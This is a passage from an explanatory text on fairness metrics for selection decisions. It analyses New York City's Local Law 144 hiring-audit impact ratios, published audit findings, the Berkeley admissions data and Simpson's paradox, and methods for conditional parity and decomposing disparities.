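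For the Adult data, whether the loss of accuracy is real depends on how someone would use the prediction. A lender wants to know whether an applicant has the income to repay a loan. The roughly 2,170 additional women whom a ratio of 0.8 requires did not earn more than $50,000, whatever the reason. Lending as if they had could harm them as well as the lender, so for this purpose the loss is real. An employer, however, might use past pay to judge ability. If discrimination had held down women's pay, some of those women would be as able as men who earned more, and selecting them would correct for pay that understates their ability.

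We can't tell from the census records how many women that would be because, unlike the fictitious applicants, the men and women in the survey differ in ways besides sex. About seven times as many men as women work more than 40 hours a week, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, and Žliobaitė and colleagues regard working hours as a reasonable explanation for a difference in pay. But discrimination may have influenced who worked long hours. A threshold of 0.8 requires the same number of additional women whatever the explanation.

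## New York City's hiring audits: a ratio for scores without a cut-off

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, requires employers to publish disparate impact ratios for automated hiring tools. Many of these tools score applicants but leave the cut-off to the employer, so there are no fixed selection rates from which to calculate the ratio. The city's first formula for these tools compared groups' average scores, and the final one compares the share of each group scoring above the median. The audits also have no outcome data like the incomes in the Adult data, so an auditor can compare groups' scores but can't check whether the high scorers would have done the job well.

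### Which tools need an audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce scores, rankings or recommendations, but only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

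The New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that, under this definition, an employer could give two tools equal weight and not need an audit of either. It raised this objection in the public comments on the first draft (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2022), but the final rule kept the wording about weight.

An employer that uses a covered tool must have had it audited within the past year by someone with no stake in the tool or the employer. The auditor must use records of real applicants, or "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. Employers may share an audit that pools their records, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found that pooled figures can hide low ratios for individual jobs.

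### The ratio for yes-or-no tools

For a tool that advances or rejects applicants, the impact ratio is the one in section 4D of the federal guidelines. The auditor must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two, which the guidelines do not require.

In the city's example, a résumé-screening tool advances 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the women's ratio is 0.98. The lowest ratio by race is 0.84, for Black applicants compared with white ones. Among the combinations of race and sex, Native American women have a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. But there are only 17 of them, and advancing eight instead of seven would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a category with less than 2% of the data, but must justify this in the report and still give the category's size and selection rate.

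The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.33 has met the same duty as one who publishes a ratio of 1, and under this law may keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, including the city's own, which its Commission on Human Rights enforces.

The audit also doesn't take legitimate factors into account. Parity, an auditing company, gave DCWP the example of a job for which all the women who apply are highly qualified and none of the men are. A good tool would then have a very low ratio for men. Parity also noted that a tool that guesses at random would look fair.

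### The first draft: a ratio of averages

For tools that output a score, the first draft of the rules defined the ratio as each category's average score divided by the highest category average. In an example from DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), white men averaged 86 for "culture fit" and Hispanic women averaged 47, a ratio of 0.55.

A ratio of average scores resembles the ratio of selection rates, because a group's selection rate is its average when each selected applicant counts as 1 and each rejected applicant as 0. But the zero point of a test score is usually arbitrary, unlike a selection rate of zero, which means that nobody was selected.

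Suppose two groups average 80 and 70. The ratio is 0.88. If the vendor subtracts 50 from every score, the averages become 30 and 20 and the ratio falls to 0.67. Every applicant keeps the same rank, and an employer who interviews the top 50 people interviews the same 50. In general, if the averages are $m_A$ and $m_B$, subtracting $c$ from every score gives

$$\frac{m_B - c}{m_A - c}.$$

A vendor could easily improve the ratio by adding the same number of points to every score. In the city's example, adding 100 points would raise the ratio for Hispanic women from 0.55 to 0.79.

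Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, raised a different problem in its comments. An average is of little use to an auditor if the scores include extreme values or cluster around two peaks. DCWP replaced the formula in its December 2022 *Statement of Basis and Purpose of Proposed Rule*, and the final rule kept the new formula.

### The final rule: the share above the median

The auditor now finds the median score of all the applicants together. A group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above that median, and its impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's. With $m$ for the median:

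$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{P(S > m \mid G = g)}{\max_h P(S > m \mid G = h)}.$$

In the city's revised "culture fit" example, 50 of 92 men (54.3%) and 34 of 76 women (44.7%) score above the median, so the ratio of their scoring rates is 0.82. The differences by race are larger, with 18 of 28 Hispanic applicants but only 15 of 40 white applicants scoring above the median, a ratio of 0.58. Among the combinations of sex and race, three of 12 Asian women score above the median, and their ratio is 0.33.

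In this example, a few people can also have a large effect on the ratios. Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the highest scoring rate, 75%, but there are only four of them. They make up 2.4% of the sample, too large a share for the auditor to exclude. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the top rate would have been 100% and every other group's ratio would have fallen by at least a quarter.

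The median rule doesn't depend on a tool's scale, because adding points to every score or stretching the scale leaves the same people above the median. It also gives every tool the same overall selection rate of about 50%, which makes tools easier to compare. But few employers advance half of their applicants. NYU Langone Health told DCWP that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, or about 29 for each position.

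The ratio at a stricter cut-off can be very different, as it was in the New Haven exams. For example, two groups of equal size might have normally distributed scores with the same spread but means half a standard deviation apart. Or they might have normally distributed scores with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 0.5.

| Share of all applicants advanced | Lower group's ratio, means half a standard deviation apart | Lower group's ratio, equal means but different spreads |
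|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 50% (the audit) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

In the first case, the audit detects a disparity but understates it for an employer who advances only the top tenth. In the second, it detects no disparity, and the employer would publish a ratio of 1. Yet a cut-off one unit above the mean selects 15.9% of the group with the wider spread and 2.3% of the other, a ratio of 0.14. A low cut-off puts the group with the wider spread at a disadvantage instead.

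### Group sizes and tied scores

The median depends on who applies, so the same tool can have a different ratio in a different applicant pool. In the first case above, the ratio is 0.67 when the groups are the same size. It is 0.63 if the higher-scoring group makes up 90% of the applicants, because the median is then higher, and 0.71 if that group makes up 10%. If the groups' means were 0.3 standard deviations apart, the ratio could range from 0.76 to 0.81 depending on the mix of applicants, so a change in the mix could move a tool across the four-fifths threshold.

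The median rule can hide a complete separation between two groups' scores. In an extreme case, 20 men and 80 women apply and every man outscores every woman. The 50 people above the median are the 20 men and 30 of the women, so the scoring rate is 100% for men and 37.5% for women, which gives a ratio of 37.5%. An employer who interviewed the top 20 would interview no women.

Tied scores are also a problem, because the ratio can depend on whether the auditor counts applicants at the median. Suppose a tool gives 100 applicants in each of two groups one, two or three stars. In group A, 30 get one star, 50 get two and 20 get three. In group B, the numbers are 30, 60 and 10. The median is two stars. Only applicants with three stars are above it, 20% of group A and 10% of group B, so the ratio is 0.50. If the auditor also counted those at the median, both rates would be 70% and the ratio would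 be 1. The city's rule uses the word "above", but *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a critique of the rule, gives a formula that includes applicants at the median.

### The ratio at every cut-off

Filippi and colleagues, who worked at Holistic AI, propose plotting the ratio at every possible cut-off. Let $Q(p)$ be the cut-off that rejects a share $p$ of all applicants. The curve for group $g$ is

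$$R_g(p) = \frac{P(S \geq Q(p) \mid G = g)}{\max_h P(S \geq Q(p) \mid G = h)}.$$

The city's ratio is the point on this curve at $p = 0.5$. They suggest reducing the curve to a single figure, either its average height or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. An auditor who knows roughly how selective employers will be can give more weight to the relevant cut-offs.

They tested the idea on a recruitment company's scores for 77,460 candidates. The company had ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 50. Checking each model by gender and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group. In three of those four, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median.

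One of those three misses was marginal, with a ratio of 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cut-off. The other two were more serious, and both were for candidates of two or more ethnicities. One model had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off, and another had 0.88 and 0.78. The original ratio of averages would have missed all three, since it was above 0.8 for every group in all four comparisons. In the fourth disagreement, which went the other way, Asian candidates had a ratio just below 0.8 at the median but 0.91 at the cut-off.

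Summarizing the curve by its average height also has weaknesses. For the two groups with equal means but different spreads, the average for the narrower group is 0.76. This reflects the disparity better than the ratio of 1.00 at the median, but is still far above the group's ratio of 0.17 when an employer advances the top tenth. For the groups half a standard deviation apart, the average is 0.66, almost the same as the ratio at the median.

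Requiring a ratio of 0.8 at every cut-off would be too strict. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, any difference in means pushes the ratio towards zero as the cut-off rises. Even when the means differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the ratio falls from 0.92 at the median to below 0.8 at a cut-off that selects 3.5% of the higher-scoring group.

If an employer has a fixed cut-off, the best measure is the ratio at that cut-off, as Filippi and colleagues agree. The New York Civil Liberties Union similarly asked the city to require that audits match the actual cut-off as closely as possible and that employers disclose any difference. The final rule does not require this. The curve is most useful when a vendor sells one tool to many employers who will set different cut-offs.

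### Parity of whole distributions

A stricter alternative avoids ratios. Strong demographic parity requires the groups to have equal selection rates at every cut-off:

$$P(S \geq z \mid G = a) = P(S \geq z \mid G = b) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The groups then have identical distributions of scores, and no employer can create a disparity by choosing a different cut-off.

An auditor can measure how far a tool is from this standard with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest parity gap at any cut-off. The distance is 20 percentage points for the groups half a standard deviation apart and 16 points for the groups with different spreads, so it detects the disparity that the median rule misses. The associated significance test needs a large sample, and Filippi and colleagues note that a non-significant result is inconclusive. With a very large sample, even a trivial difference would be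 statistically significant.

The largest gap may also be at a cut-off that nobody uses. For the groups half a standard deviation apart, the gap is largest at the median, although the ratio is much worse at higher cut-offs.

A more basic objection is that a calibrated score cannot meet this standard when the groups' outcome base rates differ. A vendor could achieve parity with Feldman and colleagues' repair, but an employer who used the repaired scores would face the 1991 Act's ban on adjusting scores by group.

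Measures based on scores can also predict poorly who gets selected. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024) compared common bias metrics with actual gaps in selection for ten language models. The metrics matched the gaps more closely in essay grading than in résumé screening, where the scores were far from normally distributed.

### A four-fifths test for shortlists

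Some tools only rank applicants, and the employer looks at the top few. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) apply the 0.8 threshold to such shortlists in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, a proposal mainly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They use language models to write résumés without personal details, then produce nine versions of each that change signals of traits such as sex, age or disability but keep the qualifications the same.

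A matching model ranks the original résumés for a job, then ranks each set of altered résumés separately. The retention rate is the share of the original top ten who are still in the top ten after the change. The researchers average this rate over the jobs and divide it by the retention rate of the originals, which is always 1. A ratio of at least 0.8 passes, a ratio from 0.7 to just below 0.8 calls for investigation, and a ratio below 0.7 fails. In a trial with five jobs and 100 candidates, all nine sets of altered résumés passed, with ratios from 0.84 to 0.92.

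For this "impact ratio", each version of a résumé is ranked only against others with the same change, so ten of every 100 make the shortlist however the model treats that group. The ratio therefore does not compare groups' chances of selection. If the model lowered every older woman's score by the same number of points, their order would stay the same and the ratio would be 1. A low ratio shows that the change altered the candidates' order, which may not disadvantage the group as a whole. The four-fifths test would miss a uniform penalty, which the researchers' separate measure of average score changes would detect.

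A ratio closer to the federal guideline would compare the groups' chances of reaching the shortlist when all applicants are ranked together. For a shortlist of the top tenth, it would be 0.41 for the groups with different means and 0.17 for those with different spreads, as shown in the last row of the earlier table.

### What the published audits contain

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 in the law's first six months. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection, with 116 audits in 44 reports from July 2023 to early November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

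The gap between those figures doesn't prove that employers broke the law, because they decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is ignoring the law, has no covered tool or has decided that its tool is exempt. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) called this problem "null compliance" in a study of the same name. They found 13 separate audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to Gerchick and colleagues.

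In the 13 reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. In the other study, 53% of the 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings can both be true because the 13 reports had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being low, about 70% of reports with 30 ratios would include a low one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

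Missing data makes the reported ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all $x$ unknown applicants belonged to one group. If $n$ known members of the group applied and the tool selected $s$ of them, the group's true selection rate is between

$$\frac{s}{n + x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s + x}{n + x}.$$

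Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 women and 50% of men, and the sex of 50 more applicants is unknown. If all 50 are women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 33% (none selected) to 67% (all selected), so the reported ratio of 1 could be as low as 0.67. Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

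Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many applicants of unknown sex the tool selected, though the law does not require this. If the tool had selected 25 of the 50 in the example, the women's rate would be at least 40%, even if all 25 rejected applicants were women and all 25 selected were men.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and some of these had little to do with real applicants. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors also calculated the ratio differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

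### Enforcement and the law in 2026

In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by DCWP under the law. In an audit that December, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. The law firm advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement.

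In August 2026, Yashwant and colleagues still listed Local Law 144 among the regulations for hiring tools. The federal retreat from disparate impact affects the law only indirectly, because the law requires employers to disclose ratios but does not make them liable for low ones. The city based its calculation on section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines but wrote the formulas into its own rules, which would survive the guidelines' repeal. However, the rules take their race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a federal reporting form, so a change to that form could alter which groups the audits compare.

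## Berkeley admissions in 1973: parity within departments

New York's audits compare groups without regard to the jobs they applied for. The best-known warning against such comparisons comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined 12,763 applications for the autumn of 1973. Berkeley admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%), a parity gap of 9.7 percentage points and a disparate impact ratio of 0.78. With equal admission rates, Berkeley would have admitted 277 more women, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

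### Looking for the departments responsible

Faculty in each department largely decided whom to admit, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for the overall shortfall of 277 women. Of the 101 departments, 85 had at least one female applicant and rejected at least one applicant of either sex. Four of these admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a combined shortfall of 64 men. Decisions within departments therefore did not seem to explain the overall shortfall of women.

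Women were admitted at a lower overall rate because they tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. They made up almost two thirds of the applicants in English but only 2% in mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues compare this to fish of the same size swimming toward a net with two sizes of mesh. If all the females try the small mesh and all the males try the large one, only males get through, even though the net treats both sexes alike.

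They then calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted men and women at the same rate. The total was about 1,433, and Berkeley admitted 1,493, or 60 more. A difference of that size in either direction would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. In the previous four years, the differences ranged from 4 fewer women than expected to 25 more, all small enough to be due to chance.

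Testing many strata at once raises the chance that at least one fair stratum will look biased. In the department with the strongest bias against women, the difference would arise by chance 69 times in 100,000. But if all 85 departments were fair, the chance that at least one would show a difference that large is about 5.7%. Some departments also had so few women applicants that their figures were consistent with both fair treatment and gross bias.

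### The six largest departments

Most later discussions use only the six largest departments, which received 4,526 applications, over a third of the total. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* gives overall admission rates of 44.5% for men and 30.4% for women in these departments, a ratio of 0.68. The counts in University of Toronto's *STA429/1007 F 2004 Handout 3* (2004) give the following rates:

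| Department | Men: applicants | Men: admitted | Women: applicants | Women: admitted | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 512 (62.1%) | 108 | 89 (82.4%) | 1.33 |
| B | 560 | 353 (63.0%) | 25 | 17 (68.0%) | 1.08 |
| C | 325 | 120 (36.9%) | 593 | 202 (34.1%) | 0.92 |
| D | 417 | 138 (33.1%) | 375 | 131 (34.9%) | 1.06 |
| E | 191 | 53 (27.7%) | 393 | 94 (23.9%) | 0.86 |
| F | 373 | 22 (5.9%) | 341 | 24 (7.0%) | 1.19 |
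| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (44.5%) | 1,835 | 557 (30.4%) | 0.68 |

No department's ratio for women is below 0.8. Department A is the only one of the six that fails the four-fifths threshold, and there men are the less selected group, with a ratio of 0.75. It is also the only department where the difference is clearly larger than chance would produce.

This is the standard example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups of data disappears or reverses when someone combines them. A group's overall selection rate is an average of its rates in the strata, weighted by where its members are. If $w_{g\ell}$ is the share of group $g$ in stratum $\ell$ and $r_{g\ell}$ is its selection rate there, then

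$$r_g = \sum_\ell w_{g\ell}\, r_{g\ell}.$$

The overall admission rate for men or women is the average of their departmental rates, weighted by the share of their applications that went to each department. These shares differed between men and women. Departments A and B, which admitted over 60% of their applicants, received 51% of the men's applications but only 7% of the women's. The other four departments admitted between 6% and 35%.

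Strictly, the paradox requires the same direction in every stratum, and departments C and E admitted men at a slightly higher rate. But the other four departments do form a strict case. Each admitted women at a higher rate than men, yet together they admitted 47% of men and 31% of women. (Pooling can also hide gaps instead of creating one, as it does in the pymetrics hiring data.)

### What conditional parity implies for the overall ratio

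Suppose every department had admitted men and women at exactly the same rate, $q_\ell$. Conditional statistical parity would then hold, and the overall ratio of group $b$ to group $a$ would be

$$\frac{r_b}{r_a} = \frac{\sum_\ell w_{b\ell}\,q_\ell}{\sum_\ell w_{a\ell}\,q_\ell} = \sum_\ell \left(\frac{w_{a\ell}\,q_\ell}{\sum_k w_{ak}\,q_k}\right)\frac{w_{b\ell}}{w_{a\ell}}.$$

The terms in the large brackets are positive or zero and add up to 1, so the overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios $w_{b\ell}/w_{a\ell}$. (This assumes that group $a$ has some members in every stratum.) It must therefore lie between the smallest and the largest of them:

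$$\min_\ell \frac{w_{b\ell}}{w_{a\ell}} \;\leq\; \frac{r_b}{r_a} \;\leq\; \max_\ell \frac{w_{b\ell}}{w_{a\ell}}.$$

In the Berkeley data, the smallest ratio of shares is 0.07, in department B, which attracted 1.4% of the women and 20.8% of the men. The largest is 3.02, in department E. If every department admitted women and men at equal rates, the overall ratio could therefore fall anywhere between 0.07 and 3.02, depending on how selective each department was. For example, if only E had admitted anyone, and had done so at equal rates, women would have been about three times as likely as men to get in.

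The limits are more useful when the groups are spread similarly across the strata. If every ratio of shares is between 0.8 and 1.25, decisions that satisfy conditional parity also meet the four-fifths threshold. If the overall ratio is outside the limits, an auditor can conclude that conditional parity fails in at least one stratum, even without selection rates for the strata.

### Splitting the gap

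Žliobaitė and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measurement. They split a parity gap into a part that the legitimate factor explains and a remainder that they call "bad discrimination". To find the explained part, they ask what the gap would be if each stratum had used a single acceptance rate for both groups, and they take the average of the two groups' actual rates as that single rate:

$$\text{explained} = \sum_\ell (w_{a\ell} - w_{b\ell})\,\frac{r_{a\ell} + r_{b\ell}}{2}.$$

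The explained part estimates the composition effect. Subtracting it from the total gap leaves

$$\text{unexplained} = \sum_\ell \frac{w_{a\ell} + w_{b\ell}}{2}\,(r_{a\ell} - r_{b\ell}),$$

which is the average difference in selection rates within strata, weighted by the groups' average share of each stratum.

The paper adds discrimination to its earlier university example, with 1,000 applicants of each sex and two programmes. Medicine receives applications from 800 women and 200 men, and computer science from 200 women and 800 men. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science accepts 35% and 45%. Overall, the university accepts 19% of women and 41% of men. If each programme accepted both sexes at the average of its two rates, 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, the university would accept 24% of women and 36% of men. The choice of programme therefore explains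 12 points of the 22-point gap and leaves 10 unexplained.

Discrimination against women has lowered medicine's overall acceptance rate to 17%, because most of its applicants are women. Using this rate instead of the average would make medicine look more selective than it would be without discrimination, and would raise the explained part from 12 points to 15.6. Žliobaitė and colleagues justify the average with a simple model of prejudice, in which a biased decision-maker adds a fixed number of points to each man's score and subtracts the same number from each woman's. The fraction of men who gain a place is then about the same as the fraction of women who lose one, so the fair rate is roughly halfway between the two observed rates. They acknowledge that a university with a fixed number of places might need a different rule, because using the averages can change the total number of people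 accepted.

For the six Berkeley departments, the calculation gives:

| Department | Share of men | Share of women | Average admission rate | Explained (points) | Unexplained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.7% | 5.9% | 72.2% | 17.9 | −3.7 |
| B | 20.8% | 1.4% | 65.5% | 12.7 | −0.6 |
| C | 12.1% | 32.3% | 35.5% | −7.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 15.5% | 20.4% | 34.0% | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| E | 7.1% | 21.4% | 25.8% | −3.7 | 0.5 |
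| F | 13.9% | 18.6% | 6.5% | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | 17.8 | −3.6 |

The columns don't quite add up because of rounding. The choice of department explains 17.8 points, more than the total gap of 14.2. The unexplained part is therefore negative, so departments admitted women at slightly higher rates than men on average. If every department had used its average rate for both sexes, the overall ratio would have been 0.63, lower than the actual 0.68.

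The size of the apparent advantage for women depends on the choice of rates, and almost all of it comes from department A. The average gives the admission rate of A's 108 women the same weight as that of its 825 men. With men's rates throughout, the explained part is 14.3 points and the remainder is −0.1. With women's rates, they are 21.3 and −7.1. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, apply another standard method to the same departments, weighting each by its total number of applicants. This gives adjusted admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Under all these methods, the choice of department accounts for the entire gap, but the estimated advantage for women within departments ranges from practically nothing to 7 points.

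### Correcting the training data within each stratum

Žliobaitė and colleagues wanted to train models on past decisions without reproducing the unexplained part of the gap. Removing sex from the inputs didn't achieve this in their simulated university, because a decision tree still penalised the programme that women preferred. Requiring equal predicted rates within each programme isn't enough either, because the model could still give both sexes the lower rate that past discrimination had produced in medicine. They therefore changed the training data so that both groups had the average rate in every stratum.

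Their first method, local massaging, changes the recorded decisions. A model ranks the applicants in each stratum by their chance of acceptance. The method relabels men who narrowly got in as rejected and women who narrowly missed as accepted. It chooses people near the boundary because a fixed bias of a few points would have changed the outcome only for them. In the medicine programme above, it would relabel 40 women and 10 men to bring both rates to 20%.

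Local preferential sampling leaves every decision as it is and changes how often each person appears in the data. For women in medicine, it deletes some who narrowly missed and duplicates some who narrowly got in. Reaching 20% requires 40 deletions and 40 duplications. (The published pseudocode halves both numbers, which would bring the rate only to 17.5%.)

The researchers tested both methods on 15,696 records from the Adult data and on 60,420 records from the Dutch census of 2001, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high-income occupation. They treated each available attribute in turn as the legitimate factor. Older "global" versions of the methods, which are designed to equalise overall rates, overcorrected. On the Adult data, they favoured women when the legitimate factor was marital status and, to a lesser extent, when it was age or working hours.

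The local methods reduced the unexplained gap on the Adult data to nearly zero, except when massaging used relationship status as the factor. They worked less well on the Dutch data. The methods are designed for cases in which a model can predict sex from other attributes, and no other attribute in the Dutch data was very strongly correlated with sex, so they had less to correct. Accuracy fell by at most 5%, measured against the original, possibly discriminatory labels.

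Dividing people by several legitimate factors at once can produce tiny strata, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to group similar people, leaving out attributes that closely tracked sex. This again removed the unexplained gap without overcorrecting. A decision-maker can also leave the training data unchanged and apply separate cut-offs within each stratum, as an optimal rule does under conditional parity.

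All of this assumes, as Žliobaitė and colleagues state, that past discrimination was based directly on sex and did not operate through the legitimate factor. If the programme or department was itself a means of excluding women, the methods would preserve its effect.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, proposed a related measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a standard first piece of statistical evidence for discrimination cases in the European Union. Instead of comparing selection rates, it compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted. Within stratum $\ell$, the disparity for group $b$ is

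$$\mathrm{DD}_\ell = P(G = b \mid D = 0, L = \ell) - P(G = b \mid D = 1, L = \ell).$$

A positive value means that the group makes up more of the rejected than of the accepted. The usual summary weights each stratum by its number of people, $n_\ell$, out of a total of $n$:

$$\mathrm{CDD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_\ell n_\ell\,\mathrm{DD}_\ell.$$

Across the six Berkeley departments combined, women were 46.1% of rejected applicants and 31.7% of admitted applicants, a disparity of 14.4 points. Conditioning on department reduces it to −1.9 points.

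The measure suits European law because a claim of indirect discrimination there begins with a comparison of groups. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that under the UK version, which they consider broadly the same as the EU's, a neutral criterion is unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the decision-maker can't justify it. The claimant doesn't have to prove why the criterion has that effect. Courts decide case by case whom to compare and how large a disparity matters, so Wachter and colleagues offer their measure as evidence for a judge to interpret rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

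Within a stratum, the disparity is zero exactly when selection rates are equal, so a value of zero in every stratum is the same as conditional statistical parity. Its size is harder to interpret. If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the two groups' shares of the people in a stratum, and $r$ is the selection rate for everyone in it, then

$$\mathrm{DD} = \frac{v_a v_b}{r(1-r)}\,(r_a - r_b).$$

The disparity is therefore small whenever one group is small. If an employer hires half of 990 majority applicants and none of 10 minority applicants, the minority makes up 2% of the rejected and 0% of the hired, so the disparity is only 2 percentage points even though the employer rejected every minority applicant.

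Averaging over strata can also hide large gaps in opposite directions. Bickel and colleagues illustrated this problem in their own measure with two invented departments. "Machismatics" has 400 male and 200 female applicants and admits 250 men and 50 women. "Social warfare" has 150 male and 450 female applicants and admits no men and 200 women. Compared with equal treatment, women lose 50 places in one department and gain 50 in the other, so the net difference is zero. Conditional demographic disparity is 33 points in the first department and −38 in the second, which average to −2.

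A mild version of this occurs in the real data. If each of the six departments had admitted women at its rate for men, 555 women would have got in, compared with the actual 557. Women got about 32 fewer places than they would have at the men's rates in departments C and E, and about 34 more in the other four. The shortfalls in C and E are small enough to be due to chance, but they can't be seen from the total alone.

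### The case for conditioning on department

The strongest reason to condition on department is that departments made the decisions. To equalise the overall admission rates without adding places, the six departments would have had to give women about 155 of the places that went to men, although four of them already admitted women at a higher rate than men. A department can fairly object to correcting a gap that its own decisions did not cause.

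Conditioning also helps locate the problem. Bickel and colleagues warn that the campus-wide figures would have led federal agencies to feel justified in withholding research funds from Berkeley. This would have hurt women too, because research funds supported many graduate students. They conclude, "If prejudicial treatment is to be minimized, it must first be located accurately".

They did not conclude that women had equal opportunities. In their view, upbringing and schooling steered women towards fields with more applicants per place, less funding and often worse job prospects. Mathematics was an important part of this. Across 83 graduate programmes, those that required more undergraduate mathematics tended to admit a larger share of their applicants (correlation 0.38). Women who had missed the earlier courses could not apply to these programmes.

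### When the factor is itself the result of discrimination

Conditioning on department treats the number of places in each department as given, but the university decided those numbers. Suppose Berkeley had moved 100 places from department A to department E, with men and women sharing the loss and the gain in proportion to their applications to each department. Women would have lost about 12 places in A and gained about 67 in E, raising the overall ratio from 0.68 to 0.79. A university that gave fewer places to the fields women preferred could satisfy conditional parity in every department and still disadvantage women. Berkeley may have had good academic reasons for its distribution of places, but equal admission rates within departments can't establish that.

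Discrimination may also have influenced which departments applicants chose. If a department had a reputation for treating women badly, fewer women would apply, and conditioning on department would count the effect of that reputation as explained. The records contain only the applications women made, so they don't show whether women avoided a department because they preferred another or because they were deterred.

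The problem is clearest when the decision-maker created the factor. Suppose an employer has 100 men and 100 women, and its past discrimination in promotions has left 50 men and 25 women in senior posts. It now pays a bonus to 60% of senior staff and 20% of junior staff, without regard to sex. The bonus goes to 40% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.75. With seniority as the legitimate factor, the decomposition attributes all 10 percentage points to composition and none to discrimination, although the employer's discrimination produced the whole gap. Conditioning correctly shows that the employer awarded bonuses equally within each grade, but it wrongly implies that women would have received fewer bonuses even without discrimination.

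### When conditioning creates a misleading comparison

Comparing men and women within a department can mislead even if nobody discriminated in the choice of department. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel in the 1970s. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) returns to it and considers an unrecorded factor, such as technical skill or state of residence, that affects both where people apply and whether they get in.

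For example, suppose that half of all men and half of all women are well prepared for engineering. Men apply regardless of their preparation, but only well-prepared women apply. An engineering department then receives applications from 100 men, 50 of them well prepared, and 100 women, all well prepared. If it admits 80% of well-prepared applicants and 40% of the others, without regard to sex, it admits 80% of the women and 60% of the men, so a fair department appears to favour women. Those rates are close to department A's 82% and 62%, but no record of applicants' preparation exists to confirm this explanation.

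Now suppose the department discriminates, admitting only 60% of well-prepared women but 80% of equally prepared men. It still satisfies conditional statistical parity because it admits 60% of each sex overall. The two sexes were equally prepared in the population as a whole, and conditioning on department created the difference in preparation between the men and women being compared.

Bickel and colleagues assumed that men and women applying to the same field were equally qualified, and they said that the study of bias depended on this assumption. They said it could in theory be checked against test scores and earlier grades, but that the practical difficulties were enormous. They also admitted that the assumption was false in its broadest form.

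Bhadane and colleagues asked whether the six-department data could prove discrimination if such a hidden factor might exist. If sex had no direct effect on admission, the data would have to satisfy an inequality for every department $\ell$:

$$\max_g P(D = 1, L = \ell \mid G = g) + \max_g P(D = 0, L = \ell \mid G = g) \leq 1.$$

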